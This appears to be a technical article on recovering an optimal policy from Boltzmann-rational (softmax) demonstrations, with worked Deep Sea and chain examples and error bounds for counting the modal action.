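# Recovering an agent's optimal policy from noisy-rational demonstrations: what the Boltzmann-rationality assumption buys and when identification fails

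## Demonstrations, values and the softmax choice rule

Learning from demonstrations is the part of machine learning that studies how to learn a task from a record of another agent, the demonstrator, performing it. The demonstrator may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Demonstrators make mistakes, and an observer who wants to avoid repeating them needs some assumption about how they arise. The usual assumption, called Boltzmann rationality or the softmax rule, is that the demonstrator knows how good each action is and chooses better actions more often. The odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes this rule as the default account of random choice in reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents learn to collect reward.

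### A small decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of where each action leads. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

*Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) runs its experiments on Deep Sea, a test problem simple enough to work through by hand. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and sinks one row per step for ten steps, choosing left or right at each step. Choosing left carries no penalty, while choosing right carries a penalty of 0.01 and fails one time in ten, in which case the agent sinks without changing column. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it ends in the bottom right corner, which requires moving right successfully at all ten steps.

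In Deep Sea, a state is a column and a depth. One run from top to bottom is an episode, and its length, ten steps, is the horizon. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Problems with no fixed end usually also have a discount rate γ, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. When γ is below 1, an endless stream of rewards still has a finite total. Deep Sea needs no discounting because its episodes have a fixed length.

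The optimal value Q*(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. One finds it by working backwards from the last step. There, an agent still on course that chooses right incurs a penalty of 0.01 and has a 0.9 chance of the bonus, so the value of right is 0.9 × 1 − 0.01, or 0.89. One step earlier it is 0.9 × 0.89 − 0.01, or 0.791, and at the start it is about 0.28 (own calculation, like the other Deep Sea figures below). Left is worth 0 in all these states, because a single move left puts the bonus out of reach. An agent already off course does best by moving left to avoid the penalty.

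The gap, written Δ, is the difference in optimal value between the best action and the next best. In Deep Sea it is 0.28 at the start, 0.89 on the last step of a perfect descent, and only 0.01 anywhere off course. A mistake at the start therefore loses far more value than a mistake made after the agent has already missed the bonus.

The visit probability is the chance that a policy is in a given state at a given step. For example, the optimal policy begins its last step still on course with probability 0.9^9, or 39 per cent. A state is reachable if the optimal policy visits it with positive probability at that step. Column 1 at depth 3 is unreachable because the optimal policy always goes left after one failed move, but a noisier agent can easily get there by going right, left and right again.

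### The rule and its parameter

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in state s chooses action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. The exponential turns every value into a positive weight, and the division makes the weights add up to one. For any two actions the sum cancels, and the odds of a over b are exp(β[Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)]). The odds of the best action over its nearest rival are therefore exp(βΔ).

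The rationality parameter β, which is never negative, sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 every weight equals 1 and the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random. As β grows without limit, the choices approach the optimal policy. What a value in between amounts to depends on the gap:

| State in Deep Sea | Gap | Best action at β = 0 | at β = 5 | at β = 50 | at β = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
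| Start | 0.28 | 50% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Last step, on course | 0.89 | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Off course | 0.01 | 50% | 51% | 62% | 99% |

A demonstrator with a fixed β can look nearly optimal in one state and nearly random in another. In this form of the model, all error arises when the demonstrator chooses an action. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *Informed Posterior Sampling* that β measures the precision of decisions even when the demonstrator knows the values exactly.

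The name comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each state of a physical system at a given temperature. As the temperature falls, the system spends more of its time in the best state, meaning the one with the lowest energy. High β corresponds to low temperature, so β is an inverse temperature. Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call β a temperature, and elsewhere the same quantity is called α, a "rationality coefficient" or "deliberateness".

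β also has no meaning apart from the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the demonstrator's behavior unchanged. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simulated demonstrators with β of 2 in small grid worlds, 3 in a lunar-landing game and 5 in a highway-driving simulator, but the driver's higher β does not imply that it is the most skilled.

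### Where the rule comes from

The formula is older than reinforcement learning. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same regardless of which other options are available. He proved that choice probabilities obey this axiom exactly when each option i can be assigned a positive number v_i such that its probability is v_i divided by the sum of the v's of the available options. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) restates this result. The axiom does not determine the values of v, which the softmax rule sets to exp(βQ*).

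Luce's rule can also be derived from random errors in how a chooser values options. In a random utility model, the chooser adds a fresh random error to the value of each option and takes the option with the largest total. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927 with normally distributed errors, and the economist Daniel McFadden later developed the approach for practical use. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)), the choice probabilities follow Luce's rule exactly.

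Yellott's short proof can be pictured as a race between actions. Each action's total is β times its value Q* plus a Gumbel error, which equals −log Y, where Y is an exponential random waiting time, like the time until a radioactive atom decays. The action with the largest total has the smallest Y / exp(βQ*), and this ratio is itself a waiting time, for an event that occurs at rate exp(βQ*). The probability that an action's event occurs first is its share of the combined rate, which is the softmax formula. In the original units of value, the noise has scale 1/β, so a small β means large errors.

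McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, and Yellott both report that among independent, identically distributed errors, only Gumbel errors give this result. (Their names for the distribution, "Weibull" and "double exponential", can confuse a modern reader.) But Yellott notes that for choices between two options, normal errors lead to virtually the same predictions, so the two models are hard to distinguish using data on pairs.

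The rule has a mixed record as a model of how people choose. In the early 1970s, McFadden used it to forecast ridership on the San Francisco area's BART railway before it opened. He predicted that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15 per cent. The observed figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. He conceded in Access Magazine that he had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because he had overestimated how far people would walk to a station.

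The economist Gérard Debreu had already found a weakness in the axiom in 1960. McFadden illustrates it with people who are indifferent on average between a bicycle and a pony. If they could also choose a second bicycle that differs only in colour, one would expect half of them still to take the pony, but under Luce's rule only a third would.

The softmax rule entered inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, in 2007. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) had assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, so it did not allow for mistakes. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assumed only that the demonstrator tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time. From this they argued that the larger Q*(s,a) is, the more likely the demonstrator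 is to choose a. They made the probability proportional to exp(αQ*), where α corresponds to β, and used Bayes' theorem to infer a probability distribution over reward functions from the recorded choices.

They defended the exponential only by saying that it fitted the assumptions and was "easy to reason with", though many other rules would have fitted them too. The claim that better actions are more likely is separate from the claim that their probabilities follow this exact formula, and much depends on which claim an argument uses.

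Pitis has since given the rule a firmer foundation by deriving its exponential form from Luce's independence condition and a monotonicity condition. However, the values in that derivation obey a "soft" version of the backward calculation above, so they are not the Q* of Ramachandran and Amir. This difference matters because what we can infer from a demonstrator's choices depends on which values guide them. The rule also describes a demonstrator who has finished learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to an agent that is still learning, but has to add the assumption that the agent's value estimates converge to the true values.

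### Three things an observer might want

Copying the demonstrator, recovering the optimal policy and recovering the reward are different aims, though the literature often runs them together.

Copying means reproducing the demonstrator's action probabilities, errors included. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes as training a model to predict the demonstrator's action from what the demonstrator observed. This requires no theory of error, but it doesn't improve on the demonstrator. In Deep Sea, the optimal policy wins the bonus in 35 per cent of episodes. A softmax demonstrator with β = 5 has ten chances to go wrong, so it and a perfect copy of it both win the bonus in only 14 per cent. Hao and colleagues remark that the target policy in imitation learning may not be optimal.

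To recover the optimal policy, an observer has to know which action is best in each reachable state, but not how much better it is or why. If we assume that, despite the demonstrator's errors, the best action is also the modal action, the one chosen most often, then the observer can count the choices in each state and take the most frequent one. This method is called the counting estimator. In Deep Sea it would raise the observer from 14 per cent to 35, even though no demonstrator did that well. The softmax rule guarantees that the most frequent action is the best, which a record of choices alone does not.

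Recovering the reward is more ambitious still. Cundy and Filan (2018) give an example in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A taxi driver on a five-by-five grid incurs a penalty of 1 for every move, except moves into a few cells that carry no penalty, perhaps because traffic is light there or the driver likes the road. An observer sees only the driver's moves and has to work out which cells carry no penalty.

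Knowing the reward remains useful when the environment changes. If moves to the right in Deep Sea began to fail half the time, the best first move would be left. An observer could calculate this from the rewards but not from the old policy alone. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir describe a four-state process in which at least three quite different kinds of reward would explain a single policy.

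How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate observe that a reward used only to imitate the demonstrator well need not match what the demonstrator cares about. It does need to match if the purpose is to learn a person's preferences. A reward function and a model of the environment together determine which policies are optimal, but an optimal policy does not determine the reward.

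### What unlimited data would settle

An observer can fail at any of these aims in two ways. One is a failure of identification, where even unlimited data would not settle the answer. Skalse and Abate frame the problem this way, asking what a learning method converges to with unlimited data. If two reward functions produce the same softmax policy, no number of demonstrations will distinguish them. The extreme case is a demonstrator with β = 0, who chooses uniformly at random and so reveals nothing about any goal.

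The other is a failure of estimation, where the answer is identifiable but the data are too few to find it. Observed frequencies approach the true choice probabilities as repetitions increase, as McFadden notes, but they may do so slowly. At the start of Deep Sea, with β = 5, seven observed choices are enough to put the expected lead of the better action about two standard errors above an even split. Off course, the better action is also identified, but the demonstrator picks it only 51 per cent of the time, so the same assurance takes about 6,400 visits to a single state.

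The central question is therefore which of the three aims (copying the demonstrator, recovering the optimal policy, recovering the reward) the softmax assumption makes possible, and how much data each requires.

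## How choice frequencies in one state reveal the best action

Suppose a demonstrator visits the same state n times and draws an action independently from the softmax rule on each visit. The observer sees only how often each action was chosen and guesses that the most frequent one is best. This section takes n as given. How often demonstrations reach a state depends on the environment and is covered in the next section.

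Picking the most frequent action is like holding a vote in which each visit to the state counts as one ballot. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority verdict of a large enough jury is almost certainly right. In *Certified Self-Consistency*, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) work out how quickly such a vote becomes reliable when there are more than two options. They study votes among a language model's repeated answers to the same question, but their analysis requires only independent draws from fixed probabilities, so it also applies to a softmax demonstrator's choices in one state.

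### Why the best action comes up most often

Suppose the demonstrator chooses the best action with probability p1 and the second-best with probability p2. Under the softmax rule, p1/p2 = exp(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between the two actions' values. This ratio is greater than 1 whenever β and Δ are both positive. The remaining actions have values no higher than the second-best, so the demonstrator is no more likely to choose any of them. The best action is therefore the most likely choice for every β above 0, even if the demonstrator is only slightly better than random.

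Nor does the best action need a majority. Take three actions worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, so that Δ is 0.2 (own calculation, like all later figures for this example):

| | Action worth 1.0 | Action worth 0.8 | Action worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices at β = 1 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| Share of choices at β = 5 | 69% | 25% | 6% |

At β = 1 the demonstrator makes a mistake on 59 per cent of visits, but still chooses the best action most often because the mistakes are split between two other actions. The best action needs more than half of the choices only when there are two actions. With more actions, the share it needs shrinks as the mistakes spread more widely. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which an answer that appears only 20 per cent of the time wins the vote if all the other answers differ from one another.

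Taking logarithms gives log(p1/p2) = βΔ, so the choice shares in one state reveal the product of β and Δ but neither factor alone. The product is enough to rank the actions, though not knowing the factors separately makes it harder to infer values and rewards.

### The chance of a wrong pick

With few visits, the agent can easily choose a worse action most often by chance. After three visits in the example, with ties broken at random, counting picks a wrong action 56 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 21 per cent at β = 5. One could calculate these error rates exactly for any n by adding up the probabilities of all the tallies in which the best action does not lead, but a bound is more useful because the sum soon becomes unmanageable and shows little about what drives the error.

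Consider one rival, with probability p_j. Score each visit +1 if the demonstrator chooses the best action, −1 if the demonstrator chooses this rival, and 0 otherwise. The rival catches up with the best action exactly when the total score after n visits is zero or less. For any positive number t, the quantity exp(−t × total) is then at least 1, so the probability of this event cannot exceed the average of that quantity. Since the visits are independent, the average is a product of n identical factors:

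P(rival catches up) ≤ [p1 e^(−t) + p_j e^t + 1 − p1 − p_j]^n.

We can choose t freely, and the bracket is smallest when e^t = √(p1/p_j). It then equals 1 − (√p1 − √p_j)². Because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x),

P(rival catches up) ≤ exp(−n(√p1 − √p_j)²).

Counting can go wrong only if at least one of the A − 1 rivals catches up, where A is the number of actions. The strongest rival is the most dangerous, so adding up the risks gives

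P(wrong pick) ≤ (A − 1) exp(−n(√p1 − √p2)²).

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove the version that sums a separate term for each rival. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) states the result with a factor for the number of rivals, as here. Both papers use the slightly sharper expression that comes before the last step.

*Mode Estimation with Partial Feedback* (Arnal, Cabannes and Perchet, 2024) gives the same rate but omits the factor A − 1. Without that factor, the bound can fail when the best action has several rivals. Suppose the demonstrator chooses the best action half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 rivals. Picking the most frequent action after two visits, with a coin toss to settle ties, is wrong half the time, but the bound without the factor would allow an error rate of only 28 per cent (own calculation).

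The softmax rule turns this bound on probabilities into one on values. Since p2 = p1 exp(−βΔ),

(√p1 − √p2)² = p1(1 − exp(−βΔ/2))².

The gap and the rationality parameter again appear only as a product. The remaining factor, p1, is at least 1/A, because the largest of A probabilities is at least their average.

In the three-action example at β = 1, the exponent per visit is 0.41 × (1 − e^(−0.1))², or about 0.0037, and about 990 visits bring the bound below 5 per cent. At β = 5 the exponent is about 0.107, and 35 visits are enough. At β = 0.1, where the shares are almost equal, the bound doesn't fall that low until about 109,000 visits. Counting works at any positive β, but the guarantee has little practical value for a demonstrator who chooses almost at random.

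### How far the bound can be improved

These numbers are somewhat high. A normal approximation, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also derive, gives a requirement of about 360 visits at β = 1 instead of 990, and an error probability of about 0.3 per cent after 990 visits. Part of the excess comes from treating both rival actions as equally likely to catch up with the best one. If we add their separate risks instead, 803 visits suffice, because the action worth 0.5 has almost no chance of catching up by then.

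The sharper form of the bound does, however, give the correct rate at which the error shrinks. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that for large n the error probability falls as exp(−nI), with I = −log(1 − (√p1 − √p2)²). Arnal and colleagues add that no other method can do better on the same tally without further knowledge. For any rule, there is some relabelling of the options under which its error shrinks no faster than this. The result would not apply to an observer who also knew how the values in different states were related.

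A more familiar bound, (A − 1) exp(−n(p1 − p2)²/2), uses the difference between the two probabilities rather than between their square roots. It follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. In the example, it requires about 1,320 visits at β = 1 and 39 at β = 5. Li and Long point out that the two bounds differ much more when mistakes are spread over many actions. If the demonstrator chooses the best action 20 per cent of the time and each of 80 rivals 1 per cent of the time, the Hoeffding bound requires 409 visits and the square-root bound 62 (own calculation).

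Hao and colleagues use a stricter test in their proof, bounding the chance that the wrong choices together make up at least half the visits. If the demonstrator makes a mistake at most a third of the time, this chance is no more than exp(−n/18), and they assume a β large enough to guarantee that error rate. At β = 5 the three-action demonstrator makes a mistake 31 per cent of the time, so the argument applies and gives 54 visits instead of 35. At β = 1 it does not apply, but the best action is still the most common choice, so counting choices within a single state can identify it without a large β.

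All these results concern finding the most probable action, whether or not it is the best. Li and Long prove that if a wrong option is the most probable one, the chance that a vote gives the right answer shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. They had two language models, gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempt each problem in MATH-500 nine times. A wrong answer received more votes than the right one on 28.4 per cent of problems for the first model and 27.2 per cent for the second. On 6.6 per cent of problems, each model found the right answer at least once but gave a wrong one more often. Language models answering mathematics problems are not softmax demonstrators, and nothing guarantees that their errors will be rarer than their correct answers, but the figures show that the assumption that the best action is the most probable can fail often.

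### Small gaps need many visits but cost little

When βΔ is small, 1 − exp(−βΔ/2) is close to βΔ/2, and the exponent per visit is close to p1(βΔ)²/4. To keep the bound below a chosen error probability ε, the observer therefore needs about

n ≈ 4 log((A − 1)/ε) / (p1(βΔ)²)

visits. Halving the gap quadruples the number, and so does halving β. As the gap approaches zero the number grows without limit, which is why Hao and colleagues and Tang and colleagues assume a minimum gap that holds in every state of every environment under consideration. Without one, no fixed amount of data could guarantee the exact optimal policy.

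But an observer who wants good decisions may not need the exact optimal policy. If the observer mistakenly picks the second-best action and acts optimally afterwards, the loss is only Δ, the gap in value between the best two actions. In the off-course states of Deep Sea, Δ is 0.01, so an observer with no data who picks by coin toss loses only 0.005 on average.

To see how large the loss can get, multiply the cost of a mistake by the bound on its probability. For a rival with a small gap Δ, the expected loss is at most about

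Δ × exp(−n p1 β²Δ²/4).

The first factor grows with the gap while the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives a maximum product of about 0.86 / (β√(n p1)), at Δ = √2 / (β√(n p1)). Replacing 0.86 with 1.36 gives a bound that holds without approximation for every gap up to 2/β. For larger gaps, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with n, so the expected loss does too if the values lie in a bounded range. Since p1 is at least 1/A and there are A − 1 rivals, the total expected loss is of order 1/(β√n) for a fixed number of actions, however small the gaps are.

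The following figures are for two actions, β = 5 and 100 visits (own calculation, using a normal approximation):

| Gap | Share of the better action | Chance of a wrong pick | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.1% | 49% | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 51.2% | 40% | 0.0040 |
| 0.03 | 53.7% | 23% | 0.0068 |
| 0.1 | 62.2% | 0.6% | 0.0006 |
| 0.2 | 73.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.0001 |

The expected loss is largest when the gap is about 0.03, because a gap of that size is large enough for a wrong choice to matter but small enough to go undetected in the choice frequencies. Even then, the expected loss is below 0.007. With 400 visits, the largest expected loss would be about half that.

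The worst expected loss is of the order of 1/(β√n), where 1/β is the scale of the demonstrator's errors in the random utility model. The loss shrinks with √n just as the error in an average of n noisy measurements does. This limit applies to a single decision, and the losses at successive steps of an episode add up.

An observer can also decide in advance how much loss is acceptable and use that amount in place of Δ. Arnal and colleagues note that proofs of this kind usually still work if one replaces the unknown difference between options with a tolerance and asks only for an option within that distance of the best. In the three-action example, if the observer would accept the action worth 0.8, only the action worth 0.5 counts as a mistake, and at β = 1 the number of visits needed falls from 803 to 149.

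### Ties in value and ties in the count

If two actions are equally good and better than the rest, the softmax rule gives them equal probabilities, so there is no single modal action. The tally may favour either one, however many visits we observe, but both are optimal. *Sequential Mode Estimation with Oracle Queries* (2019) handles the corresponding case in statistics by defining the mode as any of the most probable options. If we likewise accept any optimal action as correct, the error bound still holds, with Δ as the gap between the optimal actions and the best of the others.

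Ties cause trouble if the aim is to reproduce one particular optimal policy. Hao and colleagues define their target as a single policy that breaks ties by a fixed order of the actions. If two actions were exactly tied in value, the most frequently chosen one would often differ from the target policy's action and count as an error, however many visits were tallied. Their assumption of a minimum gap excludes this case.

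A tie in the count, by contrast, can arise even when one action is clearly better. Hao and colleagues break these ties by a fixed order too, though a coin toss would also work. The bound above holds for any such rule because it already counts every tie as a mistake. Suppose there are two actions and the observer tosses a coin when the counts are equal. After one visit the chance of error is p2. After two it is p2² + p1p2, which is again p2, so the second visit does not reduce the chance of error.

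### Why β need not be known

The counting estimator does not use β. Any positive β puts the actions in the same order, and its value affects only how many visits the observer needs to see that order. Hao and colleagues also let β differ from state to state, which does not affect counting because the observer handles each state separately.

The parameter β can even differ between visits to the same state. Suppose the record comes from several people who agree on the values but differ in how much care they take, and a randomly chosen one of them acts at each visit. Each person with β > 0 is more likely to choose the best action than any other action, so the best action also has the highest probability when averaged over the whole group. Careless people reduce its lead but cannot reverse it, since even a person with β = 0 chooses every action equally often.

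Without knowing β and the gap, the observer cannot calculate the error bound, and so cannot tell how many visits are enough. One solution is to use the running tally to decide when to stop. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan construct a rule that works like a series of bets. Before each visit, the observer notes which action is in the lead and which is second. A stake that starts at 1 grows if the demonstrator then chooses the leader, shrinks if the demonstrator chooses the runner-up, and otherwise stays the same. The rule sets the growth and shrinkage factors so that the stake cannot grow on average if the leader is no more probable than the runner-up. In that case, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 per cent.

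The observer uses a second stake to test the leader in the same way against all the remaining actions combined. When both stakes have reached 20, the observer stops and takes the leader as the modal action. The chance of stopping on a wrong action is at most 5 per cent. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's approximate formula for the waiting time gives about 800 visits in the three-action example at β = 1 and about 30 at β = 5, although the observer never learns which β applies. With more actions, the second test can be too strict, because the modal action may well be less frequent than the remaining actions combined. For such cases, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also describe a version that tests the leader against several runners-up one by one.

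## Which states the demonstrations cover

The previous section took the number of visits n as given, but it depends on the demonstrator. The observer sees a state only when the demonstrator reaches it, so the amount of data for each state depends on the demonstrator's visit probabilities, not those of the optimal policy. In Deep Sea at β = 5, the demonstrator is still on course at the start of the last step in 16 per cent of episodes, compared with 39 per cent for the optimal policy (own calculation, like all later figures for Deep Sea and for the worked examples in this section). A hundred episodes therefore give the observer 100 choices at the start, but only about 16 in that later state.

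### How errors thin out the optimal path

Hao and colleagues put a limit on this loss, beginning with the chance of an error in a single step. Each of the A − 1 worse actions is at most exp(−βΔ) times as likely as the best one, so the chance of choosing any of them is at most

κ = (A − 1) exp(−βΔ).

Here Δ is the smallest gap in any state, which lets the same κ serve for every step.

If the optimal policy visits a state at step h with probability p, counting steps from 0, and κ is below 1, then the demonstrator visits that state at step h with probability at least (1 − κ)^h p. The proof is by induction. At step 0 no actions have been taken, so the demonstrator and the optimal policy have the same visit probabilities. Suppose the claim holds for all states at step h, and consider a state s′ at step h + 1. The optimal policy reaches s′ by being in some state s at step h, taking the best action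 there, and moving to s′. The demonstrator is in s with probability at least (1 − κ)^h times that of the optimal policy, and it then takes the best action with probability at least 1 − κ. After that action, both move to s′ with the same probability. Summing over all s shows that the demonstrator visits s′ at step h + 1 with probability at least (1 − κ)^(h+1) times that of the optimal policy.

The demonstrator may also reach s′ after a mistake, which the bound doesn't count. More crudely, the bound uses the smallest gap anywhere. In Deep Sea that gap is 0.01, so at β = 5 the bound for the last on-course state is less than one in a trillion, while the true probability is 16 per cent. The induction also works with only the gaps on the way to a given state. For the last on-course state, the smallest of these is 0.28, which raises the bound to 3 per cent.

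The softmax rule gives every action some probability, so the demonstrations have a positive probability of visiting any reachable state. Errors on the way to a state slow estimation there but do not prevent identification.

### A chain in which one mistake ends the run

The slowdown can still be severe, because the factor (1 − κ)^h shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. For example, suppose a chain has 20 steps with two actions at each, one that moves on to the next step and one that ends the run with no reward. Completing the chain earns a reward of 1. The right action is then worth 1 in every state and the wrong one 0, and because this gap is constant, a softmax demonstrator has the same error rate at every step.

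| | 90% correct per step | 60% correct per step |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality parameter β | 2.2 | 0.41 |
| Runs the demonstrator finishes | 12% | 1 in 27,000 |
| Runs that get as far as the last step | 14% | 1 in 16,000 |
| Visits that bring the error bound for one state below 5% | 8 | 149 |
| Average number of runs for that many visits to the last step | 59 | 2.4 million |
| Runs the recovered policy finishes | all | all |

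As in Deep Sea, a perfect copy of either demonstrator would fail as often as the original, but the recovered policy finishes every run. The second demonstrator clearly prefers the right action at every step but almost never completes the task, so someone who judged demonstrations by outcome would probably discard its demonstrations.

The weaker demonstrator has to make about 41,000 times as many runs as the stronger one. A factor of 19 comes from its less decisive choices, since it takes more visits to infer its preferences from them. The remaining factor of about 2,200 comes from runs that end before the last step.

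Most tasks tolerate more mistakes than this chain does. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, call environments like the chain "cliffwalks" and contrast them with tasks that have only a few critical states. A robot can cross an open room by many routes, for example, but has to choose correctly at a narrow doorway. If only four of the chain's 20 steps were critical and mistakes at the others did no harm, the demonstrator that is right 60 per cent of the time would finish 13 per cent of its runs.

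### Errors also take the demonstrator to new states

If the optimal policy never visits a state at a given step, the demonstrator can be there only after making at least one error. With horizon H, there are at most H − 1 earlier steps where that error could occur, so the probability of such a visit is at most (H − 1)κ. Hao and colleagues assume β is large enough to keep this below a third of the smallest visit probability among reachable states. The demonstrator then visits every reachable state at least twice as often as any unreachable one. Their error bound relies on this separation.

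An observer who wants to know what to do off the optimal path has the opposite interest. In Deep Sea, the optimal policy never reaches column 1 at depth 3, and the table shows how often demonstrators with different β visit it. The table's last column gives the average number of episodes needed to collect enough visits to bring the error bound below 5 per cent.

| β | Visits the last step on course | Visits column 1 at depth 3 | Episodes to learn the best action in column 1 |
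|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 35% | no number suffices |
| 5 | 16% | 20% | 48,000 |
| 50 | 39% | 2.7% | 3,700 |
| 200 | 39% | 1.1% | 840 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.07% | 6,100 |

A demonstrator with a low β is often in column 1 but chooses almost at random there, while one with a very high β would choose well but hardly ever gets there. The observer therefore learns fastest about this state when β is intermediate. For states on the optimal path in Deep Sea, a higher β always helps.

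Robotics researchers have long added noise to demonstrations deliberately so that they reach states they would otherwise miss. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) disturbs the actions of a human or computer supervisor demonstrating a task to a robot, so that the demonstrations include recoveries. When people taught a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter, this raised performance by 62 per cent on average over ordinary behavioural cloning. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5 per cent.

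Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why such recoveries can be necessary. They study continuous control, where states and actions are numbers such as joint angles and forces. A small error takes the learner slightly off the demonstrated path, where its next action is a little worse, which takes it further off. For some unstable systems, no learning algorithm that sees only undisturbed expert runs can stop this error from growing exponentially with the length of the task. Adding noise while the expert acts avoids the problem under certain smoothness conditions, provided that some runs stay free of noise so the learner sees enough of the path it is meant to follow.

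When noise alters only what the robot executes, the expert still commands the correct action, and the demonstrations record that command. A softmax demonstrator's mistakes are recorded as part of the demonstrations. Both kinds of noise show the observer new states, but with a softmax demonstrator the observer needs enough data in each state to distinguish the correct action from the errors.

Kumar and colleagues trained a learner on three simulated grasping tasks, once with successful expert runs and once with an equal amount of data from a noisy expert, including failed attempts. Its success rates were 24, 50 and 52 per cent with the expert data and 86, 90 and 92 per cent with the noisy data. The learner also received rewards, which the counting estimator does not, so it could distinguish failures from successes. But it received them in both cases, so the improvement must come from the demonstrations.

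Noise can also make the demonstrations inconsistent. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested this with a scripted expert that works through a task in phases and tracks which phase it is in. If a disturbance pushes the robot back just after the expert has moved on to a new phase, the expert continues with the new phase. The demonstrations can then contain two different intended actions at the same position, and an observer who counts choices by position alone might take the less frequent one for a mistake. Some researchers therefore try to cover more states without disturbing the expert. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes a method that learns from the demonstrations which observations and actions go together and generates new pairs, although the variety of the original data determines how much these pairs extend coverage.

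### One long run without restarts

In all these examples, each episode returns the demonstrator to the start. Tang and colleagues instead consider a single unbroken run of N steps, where the aim is the highest long-run average reward per step. Total reward has no limit in such a run, so they use relative values, which measure how much better it is to begin with one action or state than another. Their proof requires the observer to find the best action in every state, so every state has to appear in the run often enough.

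A trapdoor in the environment could prevent the demonstrator from reaching some states. Tang and colleagues therefore assume that for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second within S steps with probability at least δ, where S is the number of states. The demonstrator is not following that policy, so the proof still has to show that the demonstrator will reach the second state.

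Let D be an upper limit on the difference in value between two actions in the same state. Even the worst action then has a probability of at least

π_min = 1 / (1 + (A − 1) exp(βD)).

At each of up to S steps, the demonstrator has at least a π_min chance of choosing the same action as the policy that leads to the second state. It therefore reaches that state within S steps with probability at least δ × π_min^S. If it does not, the same minimum applies to the next S steps, whatever state it is in. The probability that it has still not arrived after k such periods is at most (1 − δ × π_min^S)^k, so the average wait is at most S / (δ × π_min^S) steps.

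After each visit to a state, the wait for the next visit is of the same kind. So over a long run, the number of visits to every state grows in proportion to N, and the chance that it falls below a certain fixed fraction of N shrinks exponentially.

That fraction depends heavily on β. With five states, two actions, D = 1 and δ = 1, the guaranteed limit on the average wait is about 3,600 steps at β = 1 and 21 million at β = 3. The same proof also requires β to be large enough that the demonstrator chooses the best action at least two-thirds of the time in each state. The conditions are compatible because π_min is positive for any finite β, but a higher β can weaken the guarantee.

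The actual wait is often much shorter. The calculation assumes that every step towards every state requires the demonstrator's least likely action, but many states lie on a route the demonstrator wants to take anyway.

An experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that a demonstration's usefulness can depend heavily on whether it gets far enough. In RiverSwim, a swimmer can collect a small reward at one end of a river or work towards a much larger one at the other. The learner received a demonstration by a softmax swimmer with β = 3 in a river of 50 states, then practised for 100,000 steps. Its regret, the reward it lost compared with the optimal policy, averaged 42,813 with a demonstration of 100 steps, 4,484 with 200 and 206 with 300, though results at 200 steps varied widely between trials. A likely explanation is that 100 steps were too few for the demonstrator to reach the large reward,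 while 300 were usually enough. The learner also used rewards and its own experience, so these figures do not measure the counting estimator alone.

### When unvisited states matter

If the task and starting states stay the same, an observer can ignore every unreachable state. A policy that takes the best action in every reachable state never enters an unreachable one, so the actions it assigns there make no difference. Hao and colleagues therefore assign an arbitrary fixed action to the unreachable states in their target policy.

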